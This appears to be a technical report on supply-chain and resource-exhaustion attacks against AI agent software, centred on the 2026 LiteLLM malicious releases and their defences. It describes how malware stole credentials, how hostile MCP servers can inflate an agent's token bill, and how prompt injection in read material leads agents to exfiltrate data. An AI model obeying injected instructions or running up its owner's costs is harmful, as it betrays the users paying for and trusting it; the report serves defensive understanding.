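# Malicious dependencies in AI agent software, and attacks that exhaust an agent's resources

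## How agent software is assembled and what each step costs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has software carry it out and reads the result, until the task ends. The action may be a web search, a database query, a shell command or an edit to a file. Most developers assemble their agents from libraries, tools and instruction files that other people publish. They usually rent the model from a company that charges for text at every step, by the token, a unit of a few characters.

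Attackers can exploit each of these habits. If they slip malicious code into a published component, they can run it on every machine that installs the component. They can also make an agent's owner pay for extra work by keeping the agent busy.

### The parts of an agent

The lowest layer of an agent is its connection to a model. Most agents don't contain a model; they send text over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and receive text back. A developer can connect through the provider's own library or through a translation layer that offers one interface to many providers. CrewAI's library for building agents supports both, with direct connections to five providers and a library called LiteLLM for more than 100 others. According to CrewAI's guide to removing LiteLLM, the drawback of using it is that it brings in many transitive dependencies, which are packages the installer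 adds because another package needs them, not because the user asked for them.

The agent framework sits above the connection. It is a library that supplies the repeating loop, tool-call handling, memory and model connections. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 51 popular frameworks for Python alone, but the five most downloaded accounted for over 93% of all downloads in April 2026. LangChain, the largest, had 233 million that month.

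Memory is a store outside the model where an agent keeps facts from one session to the next. It often comes from another supplier. For example, PyPI, the public registry from which people install Python packages, lists separate add-ons that connect Microsoft's agent framework to the memory library Mem0 and to the database Redis.

Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, describes how an agent connects to servers and chooses tools. The application that contains the model connects to each server, the server registers its tools with a description of each in ordinary language, and the model picks tools based on those descriptions. The protocol does not check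 the wording of the descriptions. A server can run on the user's own machine, where it is third-party code with local access, or on a remote machine, where its operator can change what it returns at any time.

MCP servers are harder for security teams to track than packages. A Python or JavaScript project lists its packages in a file with a known name, so a scanner can find it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that the most common name for an MCP configuration file, mcp.json, appeared in only 30.7% of the repositories that configured their servers by file. Scanners also have no vulnerability database to check MCP servers against.

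A skill is a bundle of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. *AgentFlow* (2026) points out that agents can discover, install and call tools, MCP servers and skills while they are running. A developer's pre-launch inventory may therefore be out of date by the end of the first job.

Agent frameworks also depend on ordinary packages with no particular connection to AI. Huang and colleagues found that 38 of the 51 frameworks require pydantic, which checks that data has the expected form, and 23 require requests, which fetches web pages. They warn that a faulty pydantic release would break three quarters of the frameworks. A malicious release would reach the same ones.

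### One command, many packages

A user who installs Microsoft's agent framework sees little of this. The command is `pip install agent-framework`, where pip is Python's standard installer. The registry entry for Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026) declares a single dependency, the core package at exactly the same version, with an option called "all" that adds the standard integrations. Microsoft's *agent-framework-core 1.26.0* (2026) declares seven dependencies before any integrations are added, including a reader for configuration files, a library for recording what the program does, and pydantic. Each integration has its own dependencies, which have dependencies too, and pip installs them all without asking the user about any of them. Microsoft also lets developers install the core alone and add only the integrations their project needs.

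The top layer of that chain requires one exact version, but the layer below it allows a range. The core package accepts any 2.x release of pydantic and any release of regex, a text-matching library, from November 2024 onward. Two people who run the same command a week apart can therefore receive different code. Such ranges are normal practice. Huang and colleagues counted 1,223 version requirements across the 51 frameworks, of which 35.0% fixed an exact version and 25.5% set no bound. On a fresh install, pip generally takes the newest release that the requirements allow, so a malicious release published in the morning can be on a developer's machine by the afternoon. A lockfile, which fixes the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package to be installed, prevents this until someone updates it.

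Agent software can also depend on packages it doesn't declare. Huang and colleagues mapped 54 links between frameworks and found that 40 existed only in the code, with no entry in the package's list of requirements. A user who runs such code gets an error about a missing package and presumably installs it by hand. A reviewer who read only the declared list would miss the dependency.

*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) sampled 50 popular packages from each of ten registries. The average Python package declared 4.2 dependencies and pulled in a further 6.1. The average package on npm, the JavaScript registry, declared 30.9 and pulled in 52.8, though the npm figures include packages that only a project's developers need. Python packages thus generally have fairly few dependencies, and seven declared dependencies for a framework's core is not unusual. The totals grow when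 a team combines many such packages into a working system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that companies use to gather data, train models and serve them. Together these declared 4,664 direct dependencies and resolved to 11,508 transitive packages, with about 392 million lines of code. One agent needs only a fraction of that stack, but that is still more code than anyone reads before installing it.

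### When package code runs

Package code can run at three moments before anyone calls one of its functions.

A package's code can first run during installation. Some Python packages arrive as wheels, which are prebuilt archives that pip unpacks. Others arrive as source, which pip must build by running code the publisher wrote. Packages on npm can declare scripts that the installer runs if the user's settings permit it. In both cases, the publisher's code runs even if the developer installed the package only to inspect it.

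Import is the second step. When a Python program imports a module, the interpreter runs the module's top-level statements and those of any modules it imports in turn. An agent that imports its framework on the first line therefore starts by running code from many packages its developer may never have heard of.

The third moment, interpreter startup, is the least familiar and the hardest to notice. Each time Python starts, it looks in its package folder for files ending in .pth. These files list additional places to find modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A .pth file can therefore serve as a startup hook that runs code whenever the interpreter starts, even if no program imports the package that installed the file. Running an unrelated script, a test or pip in the same environment will trigger it. Refusing installation scripts is sensible, but it doesn't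 stop malicious code from running at import or startup.

At all three moments the code has the permissions of whoever started the process, which tend to be broad on a machine that hosts an agent. In its setup instructions, Microsoft tells developers to put their model providers' credentials in environment variables or in a plain file called .env at the root of the project. This is the usual arrangement, and it lets any package in the agent's process read the credentials. An agent that files bug reports, queries a customer database and deploys software also needs a credential for each of those jobs, so a more useful agent makes its host a more valuable target. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in March 2026 attackers used a stolen credential to publish releases of LiteLLM that targeted cloud, SSH and Kubernetes credentials.

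Some agents confine what they run to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network, but the sandbox may cover less than users expect. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own machine, it covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own restrictions (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

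### The loop and its bill

Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, describes the loop that an agent runs. The agent assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

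The agent software sends the whole transcript with each call because the model retains nothing between calls. Some providers store the conversation on their servers, which reduces network traffic but doesn't necessarily save money. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Persistent Billable State* that earlier tool outputs can still count as input to later calls.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose the first prompt has *b* tokens and every step adds *d* tokens, made up of the model's request and the tool's output. The prompt at step *k* then has *b* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens. Adding up *n* steps gives

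total input = *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

which is the formula Zhang and colleagues use, in other letters. Take a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step. Ten steps read 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens. A hundred steps read 200,000 + 4,950,000 = 5,150,000. Ten times as many steps cost about 79 times as much input, because the second term grows with the square of *n*.

In real runs, too, input far exceeds output. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 learn each framework and write a small agent with it. For LangChain, the model took in an average of about 1,119,000 tokens and produced about 12,000, so input made up more than 98% of the total. The average cost was $1.14.

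That figure would have been several times higher without caching. A provider can store its computation on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, as nearly always happens in an agent's loop. Of the 1,119,000 input tokens in the LangChain runs, 1,057,000 came from a cache. Providers pass part of the saving on to customers, and *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that caching cuts input costs by up to 90%.

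It is easy to conclude that caching solves the problem, and Bolin does write that with cache hits the work of running the model becomes linear rather than quadratic. But he is describing computation. On the invoice a cached token still has a price, and the customer pays it again at every step. If cached input costs a fraction *c* of the normal rate, and every repeated token comes from the cache, the bill in full-price tokens is

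*b* + (*n* − 1)*d* + *c*[(*n* − 1)*b* + *d*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2]

The square is still there, with a smaller number in front of it. For the example above and a 90% discount (*c* = 0.1):

| Steps | Input tokens | Bill in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | 16,400 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | 605,900 |
| 1,000 | 501,500,000 | 51,050,900 |

With the caching discount, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the bill by 37 instead of 79, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 84 instead of 97. Caching slows the growth less in longer runs, although the bill stays close to a tenth of what it would be without caching.

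Capping the prompt's length does change how the total grows. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and the thousandth step in the table would need just over a million. When the transcript passes a threshold, Codex CLI replaces it with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. From then on, no step can process more than a full prompt, and the total rises roughly linearly with the number of steps. It can still rise quickly, however, and compaction doesn't limit the number of steps.

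The formula also shows that an attacker can increase total input more by prolonging the run than by lengthening each step. In the 100-step example, doubling the text that each step adds raises total input from 5.15 million tokens to 10.1 million, while doubling the number of steps raises it to 20.3 million. A single large tool result can also add many tokens if it arrives early, because the agent sends it again in every later call. If a tool returns 20,000 extra tokens at step 5 of 100, resending them in the 95 remaining calls adds 1.9 million input tokens.

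Caching also has a weakness, because it works only when a prompt matches an earlier one from the first token onward. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can announce a new list of tools mid-conversation, and that acting on the announcement can cause an expensive cache miss because the tool list sits near the top of the prompt. He presents this as an engineering nuisance, but a hostile server could presumably do it on purpose.

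### What attackers want and where they stand

Some attacks on agent software aim to run the attacker's code on the victim's machine or to steal credentials and data from it. Others aim to use up the victim's computation, time or money. Shen and colleagues put tampered dependencies in a group of threats that call for cryptographic checks on who made a component and whether anyone has altered it. They put loops that consume resources in another group, for which they prescribe quotas and monitoring. One defence can't replace the other, because an authentic tool can still run up a bill, and a spending limit won't stop a theft that takes only a second of processor time.

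Exhaustion attacks take two forms. Denial of service makes a service unavailable, or too slow to use, by exhausting something it needs, such as processor time, memory or its allowance of model calls. Denial of wallet runs up the victim's usage charges, whether or not the service stops. Zhang and colleagues trace denial of wallet to serverless computing, a kind of cloud hosting in which customers pay for each execution of their code. The victim's own settings can determine which of the two occurs. Charges keep growing unless the session has a budget, in which case the attack uses it up and the legitimate task stops half-finished.

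The publisher of a package, a skill or a locally run MCP server is in the best position to attempt either goal, because the victim installs and runs what the publisher wrote. Anyone who steals a publisher's credential or breaks into its build system gains the same position and the trust users place in the publisher.

An attacker who operates a remote MCP server, or has taken control of its responses, normally has no code on the victim's machine, so the natural goal is to exhaust the agent's resources. The attacker can pad results, ask for one more call, and tailor each response to the preceding request. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the operator approved the tool long ago and its name and description have not changed, but its replies have become malicious. Theft and code execution are harder from this position but still possible. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in mcp-remote,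 a program for connecting to remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by supplying a crafted web address during login.

A user can attack an agent when somebody else pays to run it. Companies open agents to customers or the public, and anyone who can send a request can try to make the agent work for as long as possible. Whether they can also reach credentials or run code depends on which tools the operator has connected to the agent and how tightly those tools are confined.

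The last position requires no account or business relationship. Agents read web pages, emails, documents and bug reports, and a model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only process from text it should obey. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by writing instructions into material they expect a model to read. They can tell an agent to fetch one page after another, send data somewhere, or install a package. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a file in a public GitHub repository led an assistant to copy data out of private repositories. The file's author ran no code on the victim's machine; the assistant already had access to the private repositories and copied the data itself.

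## LiteLLM, March 2026: releases published with a stolen credential

On March 24, 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The credential let them publish under the project's name, so PyPI accepted the files as it would any other release. The attackers hadn't altered the project's source code.

LiteLLM translates requests into the form each model provider accepts, so a framework that supports many providers does not have to maintain a separate connection to each. CrewAI offers it as one way to connect to a model. Developers import LiteLLM as a library or run it as a proxy, a server that forwards model requests from many programs. PyPI's *Incident Report* puts LiteLLM's installs at 15 to 20 million a week.

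Many of the people behind those installs got LiteLLM as a dependency of another package. SOCRadar, a security company, lists DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix among the packages that can install it. LiteLLM also tends to run where valuable credentials are available, since a program that uses several providers needs one for each. The malware read the environment variables that hold OpenAI and Anthropic credentials, according to an analysis that The Hacker News (2026) cites.

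### From a vulnerability scanner to a publishing credential

The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Projects run Trivy on their build systems, the machines that automatically test each change and publish new releases, and these often hold publishing credentials. TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy in late February and stole a credential, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some, and on March 19 TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy through every distribution channel at once.

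The group also tampered with the Trivy GitHub Action, a step that projects can add to their build workflows on GitHub. A workflow can refer to such a step by a tag, a label that the step's owner can move from one revision of the code to another. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious revisions, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). A project that used one of those tags ran the attackers' code at its next build, even though its workflow had not changed. The code searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials and sent out any it found.

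TeamPCP quickly used what it had stolen. By March 20 it was spreading a worm through npm that stole each victim's publishing credentials, found which packages those credentials could publish, and republished those packages with the worm inside. TeamPCP reached Checkmarx, another security company, on March 23 and LiteLLM on March 24.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) blame three weaknesses in their build system. Every step shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there as permanent secrets, and the scanning step installed Trivy without pinning its version. They say a compromised Trivy ran during a scan and read the PyPI credential along with everything else in the environment.

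That is plausible, but nobody has confirmed every step. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* checked build logs from March 19 to 24 and found that the scanning job installed Trivy 0.69.3, a clean release, in every run it sampled. It also found no use of the Trivy GitHub Action in LiteLLM's workflows. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), however, names that action as the way into both LiteLLM and Telnyx, a package that TeamPCP compromised three days later. Boost's best guess is that a developer or another job downloaded the poisoned Trivy program directly, or ran a container image that included it.

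Pinning Trivy's version in the scanning job would have helped only if the credential was stolen there. Keeping permanent publishing credentials off any machine that runs a scanner would have guarded against more of the ways it could have been stolen. The scanning job could access over 230 secrets, most of which a vulnerability scanner doesn't need.

### Two releases, thirteen minutes apart

Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code, because the attackers uploaded straight to PyPI and skipped the project's build process. A reviewer who read the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

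In version 1.82.7, the attackers put the malware in the proxy server module, so it ran when a program imported that module. According to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, importing any module of the package ran the malware. Boost and Datadog both report that only importing the proxy module did. If they are right, a developer who used LiteLLM only as a library could have installed 1.82.7 without harm.

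Version 1.82.8 removed that limit by adding a file, litellm_init.pth, that ran the malware whenever Python started. One line in the file launched a second Python process and passed it the malware as text, which the attackers had encoded twice, apparently to get past simple scanners. Python has a startup option that skips the module that reads .pth files, but using it also stops Python from finding installed packages, so few people could work that way.

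The malware generally did not run until the next Python process started in the same environment, because the process running pip had already read its startup hooks by the time it unpacked the new one. On a build machine, or on a computer where an agent launches its tools in Python, that could happen within seconds. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* slightly overstates the case when it argues that `pip install` was itself enough to run the malware because pip is a Python program.

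The malware worked in stages, which Datadog and FutureSearch describe similarly. It gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, .env files, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro counted over 50 categories of secrets. The malware also requested temporary credentials from the cloud provider's internal services and tried to fetch secrets from Amazon's managed secrets store. Moving passwords from files into that store therefore gave a team little protection if the infected program had permission to read them.

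The malware then encrypted the stolen data with a fresh key, encrypted that key with the attackers' public key, and sent the data to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. A victim who had recorded the outgoing traffic couldn't decrypt it without the attackers' private key. To keep running after a restart, the malware installed itself as a background service named "System Telemetry Service", which regularly contacted another server for further programs to run.

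The last stage targeted Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Programs inside a cluster often carry a credential for communicating with Kubernetes. If the malware found one, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and to start a new container on every machine, with high privileges and access to the machine's whole disk. It used that container to install the same background service on the machine itself. Whether this worked depended on the credential's permissions. If they were broad, one infected container was enough for the attacker to take over the whole cluster.

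### The bug that gave it away

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, noticed the attack because his laptop seized up. His code editor, Cursor, had started an MCP server that required LiteLLM, so the package was installed that morning without him installing it himself. His company had mostly retired the server. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, he explains that Cursor launched it through uvx, which downloads a Python tool with all its dependencies and then runs it. The server set no limit on the LiteLLM version, so uvx fetched 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after the attackers uploaded it.

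Because of a flaw in the startup hook, each Python process it launched read the hook at startup and launched another. McMahon saw about 11,000 processes before he forced the machine off at 11:09. The file meant to keep the malware running after a restart was on the disk but still empty.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces McMahon's investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code at first attributed the crash to the way it runs Python commands in encoded form, and told him that this was not malware. McMahon didn't believe it and kept asking. At 11:40 the agent found the hook in the installer's cache. He then had it download a fresh copy inside an isolated container, confirmed that PyPI was still serving the malicious file, and emailed PyPI's security team at 11:58. His own project was unaffected because its requirements held LiteLLM below version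 1.77.3, but that limit did not apply to the MCP server, which uvx had installed separately.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug. The delay might have been short in this case, because another user had opened a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48, ten minutes before McMahon's email. But the attackers also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, and they used it to close the warning at 12:49. Of the 334 comments that Boost later collected on the warning, 293 were spam, mostly variations on "thanks, that helped", from accounts that looked like those of real developers. A few minutes after closing the warning, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

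### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. Quarantine blocks installation while administrators investigate.

PyPI's figure fits the other evidence. If we count from the first upload at 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email, and the quarantine at about 13:11. The shorter figure can't be right, because McMahon downloaded the malicious file 79 minutes after the first upload. FutureSearch's own later analysis nevertheless put the quarantine at 11:25 and counted 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes before it. That count is probably accurate for the first part of the attack. PyPI counted more than 119,000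 downloads over the whole attack.

A company that rebuilt its software at 12:30 and trusted the 40-minute figure would have concluded that it was safe. LiteLLM was more cautious in its detailed advice than in its headline, and warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package through pip between 10:39 and 16:00. PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00.

On March 27 TeamPCP published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for telephone services. This time the malware ran on import and downloaded an audio file. Hidden in the sound data was a second stage that collected credentials and encrypted them with the same public key as in the LiteLLM attack. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes and quarantined the package after 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM had stayed up. PyPI says that reports from people whose judgement it gives extra weight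 triggered the quarantine automatically.

### What the attackers took

Neither download count measures the number of victims, because a build system may download the same package dozens of times a day and some who received 1.82.7 never imported the proxy. Better evidence of the theft came in August 2026, when the security company CloudSEK described roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. CloudSEK linked the files to more than 2,500 organizations, though *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) stresses that this figure measures potential exposure. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) gives a narrower count, which covers five days in March.

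eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of 433,909 files, of which 118,829 are dumps from build machines. Some coverage reported 434,000 build pipelines, which seems to be a mislabelled file count.

SOCRadar found that 95% of the 2,500 organizations were already in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, which leaves about 125 that could have entered through LiteLLM. The true number may be higher, because the files come from build systems and might not cover developers' laptops. Corgea (2026) adds that the data isn't evidence that the attackers used every credential they collected.

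Investigators estimate that the whole campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and led to cleanup costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Otto. LiteLLM's share is unknown. On August 26, Australian police arrested two men in Western Australia and charged them with a combined 14 offences over their alleged part in TeamPCP.

### Who received the newest version

PyPI used the download count to estimate how many LiteLLM users take whatever version is newest. The calculation is simple:

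119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute, and PyPI takes roughly 1,700 a minute as typical. At that rate, 780 a minute is about 46% of the usual traffic. Across the whole range it is between 39% and 53%, which PyPI rounds to 40–50%. The estimate assumes that installs were at their average rate during the attack, which ran from early to mid-morning on a Tuesday, US East Coast time. If fewer people than usual were installing LiteLLM then, the share who received a malicious version was higher.

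FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency and checked whether each one's stated requirement would have allowed the malicious versions.

| Requirement for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum above 1.82 | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum below 1.82 | 74 | No |
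| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

Of the packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% were open to the attack, far more than the 40–50% of installs that took the newest version. Lockfiles probably explain much of the difference, because an application can install a pinned version of LiteLLM even if a package it uses accepts nearly any version.

### Lockfiles

A lockfile records the version and hash of every package an application needs, including transitive dependencies. The hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and in practice it changes if the file does. On later installs, the installer fetches only the listed versions, computes the hash of each download and stops if it doesn't match. Anyone who installed from a lockfile made before March 24 was therefore safe, even if the underlying requirements allowed newer versions. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected, because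 its build fixed the versions of its dependencies.

A lockfile needs to record hashes as well as version numbers. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, doesn't produce a lockfile because it records only versions. If an attacker managed to offer a different file under an old version number, an installer that checked only the version would accept it.

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so a file that was malicious from the start will still pass the check. A developer who regenerated a lockfile during the attack would have recorded 1.82.8 with a valid hash, and every colleague who later installed from that lockfile would have received the malware too.

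A library's lockfile also protects only its developers' own builds. A person who installs the library gets the newest versions that its requirements allow. McMahon had the same problem when an editor automatically installed an MCP server without a lockfile. Agent users are likely to face this often, since uvx and its JavaScript counterpart npx are common ways to launch MCP servers. FutureSearch has since moved its server to a remote machine, where the company controls the installed version.

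### Dependency cooldowns

Since everyone has to update eventually, PyPI also recommends a dependency cooldown, a rule that blocks package versions published less than a set time ago. A one-day cooldown would have made an installer skip the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx and choose older ones. PyPI advises developers to set the rule for their whole machine so that it applies to every install. A machine-wide cooldown in uv, the installer that includes uvx, should also have covered McMahon's MCP server.

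The idea predates the attack. Willison (2026), in *22 posts tagged “supply-chain”*, records that William Woodruff named it in November 2025 and argued that it costs almost nothing and defeats most attacks of this kind, because people usually discover them within hours. By the time of the LiteLLM attack, most of the main installers for Python and JavaScript supported some form of it, though pip accepted only a fixed date until its April 2026 release. SecurityWeek's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default for routine updates in Dependabot, its tool for proposing new versions of dependencies.

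One objection to cooldowns is that they delay security patches. While users wait to install the fix for a serious flaw, attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was, and exploit it. The usual answer is to exempt security updates. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, do so by default, and developers can lift the cooldown for a single install in pip or uv. PyPI recommends combining cooldowns with a scanner that flags vulnerable packages. This seems a good answer when the flaw has a public advisory, but if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, tools can't identify the release as urgent, and users with a cooldown stay exposed longer.

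The other objection is that if everyone waited three days, a malicious release might go unnoticed during that time and then reach everyone. The LiteLLM case partly supports this, since McMahon found the malware by being infected within minutes of its release, and noticed it only because it had a bug.

Defenders of cooldowns can reply that ordinary users don't have to be the ones who find the malware. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan packages and report malware, and they can inspect a file without running it on a machine that holds real credentials. Telnyx is the better evidence, because the first report came in under two hours even though nothing in the published accounts suggests that its malware crashed anyone's computer. However, researchers were already hunting for TeamPCP that week, so a less prominent package in a quieter month might have to wait longer. A universal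 cooldown is also a long way off, given that nearly half of LiteLLM's installs were taking the newest version. Malware that stays dormant until the waiting period has passed would be a harder problem for cooldowns, because the delay helps only if someone recognizes the threat in time.

### Closing old releases to new files

Until July 2026, PyPI let maintainers add files to a release at any time, even years after publishing it. A release is a version number with one or more files attached, typically a source archive and several wheels for different systems and versions of Python. An attacker with a stolen credential could have attached a malicious wheel to an old, trusted version. Some users who had pinned that version without recording hashes would then have installed the malicious wheel, because pip generally prefers a suitable wheel to a source archive.

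PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's maintainers knew of no case in which attackers had added files to an old release, and thought attackers had not noticed that they could. Developers had discussed restricting late uploads since January 2024, but some projects relied on them to add support for new versions of Python. The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks revived the discussion. In the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a supporter of the change argued that attackers were by then exploiting every kind of reference whose contents could change, and that many users still had no lockfiles.

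PyPI's staff then measured how disruptive the rule would be. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a Python 3.14 wheel to a release more than 14 days old. Attendees at a packaging summit broadly agreed that such projects could publish a new version instead, and PyPI adopted the rule on July 8.

The two-week allowance exists partly because maintainers upload a release file by file, and PyPI can't tell when the last file has arrived. PyPI plans to add a signal for this, and until then asks users not to treat an old release as formally closed. The rule would not have stopped the March attacks, because TeamPCP published new versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx. It does prevent someone with a stolen credential from adding files to old releases, which protects people who stay on those versions and saves administrators from searching years of releases after a theft. Both projects have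 also adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build workflow that holds a short-lived credential, so their build systems no longer need to store a permanent one.

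## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious release signed by the official pipeline

On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, through the project's official release system. The March attackers had uploaded their files straight to PyPI with a stolen credential, and LiteLLM had since rebuilt its release system so that no such credential existed. The October attacker instead stole access to three GitHub accounts and used them to make the new system build, sign and upload the malware, so its signature was genuine.

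### How a registry recognizes a build

When a project publishes with a permanent credential, the registry accepts files from anyone who holds it. Trusted Publishing removes the need for one. A maintainer first tells PyPI which GitHub account, repository and workflow file may publish the package. Each upload then goes as follows:

1. The workflow starts and requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a short message, signed by GitHub, that names the repository, the workflow file and the revision of the code.
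2. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI.
3. PyPI verifies GitHub's signature and compares the names with those the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes.

The project's safety now depends on its GitHub accounts, because anyone who can change and start the registered workflow can publish the package.

The workflow can also sign an attestation, a statement of where and how a package file was built. Many projects do this through Sigstore, a free public signing service. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore with an identity token from GitHub. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that workflow. The workflow uses the private key to sign the attestation, which contains the file's name and hash, then discards the key. A public log keeps a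 permanent record of the signature.

In a provenance check, a user who has downloaded the file computes its hash, verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate names the expected repository and workflow. The check helps only if someone runs it and knows which workflow to expect. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for container images, supports both this kind of signing, which its developers call keyless, and signing with an ordinary key that the project stores.

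A framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard provenance is to fake. At build level 1 the provenance exists, but a dishonest publisher could have made it up. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. At level 3 the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps that the project's developers write.

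A valid attestation proves that the named workflow, in the named repository, produced a file with this hash. It doesn't prove that the source code was harmless or that the people who approved the release were who they appeared to be. Even at level 3, a build service that receives malicious source will produce a malicious package with accurate provenance. SLSA has a separate set of levels for how a project controls changes to its source, and the highest requires review by two people, which an attacker who controls two reviewers' accounts can also satisfy.

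Provenance checks are still useful against simpler attacks. If LiteLLM had been publishing attestations in March, the malicious versions would have stood out, because no LiteLLM workflow built them. But attackers had found a way around these checks before October. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked a September campaign to a compromised npm package with valid Trusted Publishing provenance.

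### The release system LiteLLM built after March

LiteLLM announced its new system, CI/CD v2, on March 30. LiteLLM moved tests and security scans into isolated environments, and moved releases to a separate repository so that someone who broke into a test job would have more trouble publishing a release. It switched PyPI uploads to Trusted Publishing and made its Docker release tags immutable, so that nobody could point an existing version number at a different container image. It planned to add SLSA provenance later.

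LiteLLM also began signing its container images, using one stored key for all of them. Users could check an image against the matching public key in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. LiteLLM advised them to fetch that key from a specific commit, since nobody can alter a commit without changing its hash.

LiteLLM hoped these measures would make users confident that its releases were "safe and from us". A signature can be evidence that a release came from LiteLLM, but not that it is safe.

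### From a leaked key to a signed release

LiteLLM posted updates throughout its investigation, and some of them were wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, repeats an early theory that the attacker found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. Later the same day, LiteLLM published its final account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), which traces the attack to a mistake in May.

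On May 27 someone committed a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. It contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't make a leaked key safe, because others may have copied the key and GitHub can keep the old version available. Wang's account links to what appears to be the overwritten commit, so that commit was probably still readable in October.

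The platform's agents proposed code changes on GitHub, which required a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given the platform a token that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organization and came from GitHub's command-line program. A token for a dedicated account, limited to the repositories the agents worked on, would have been enough.

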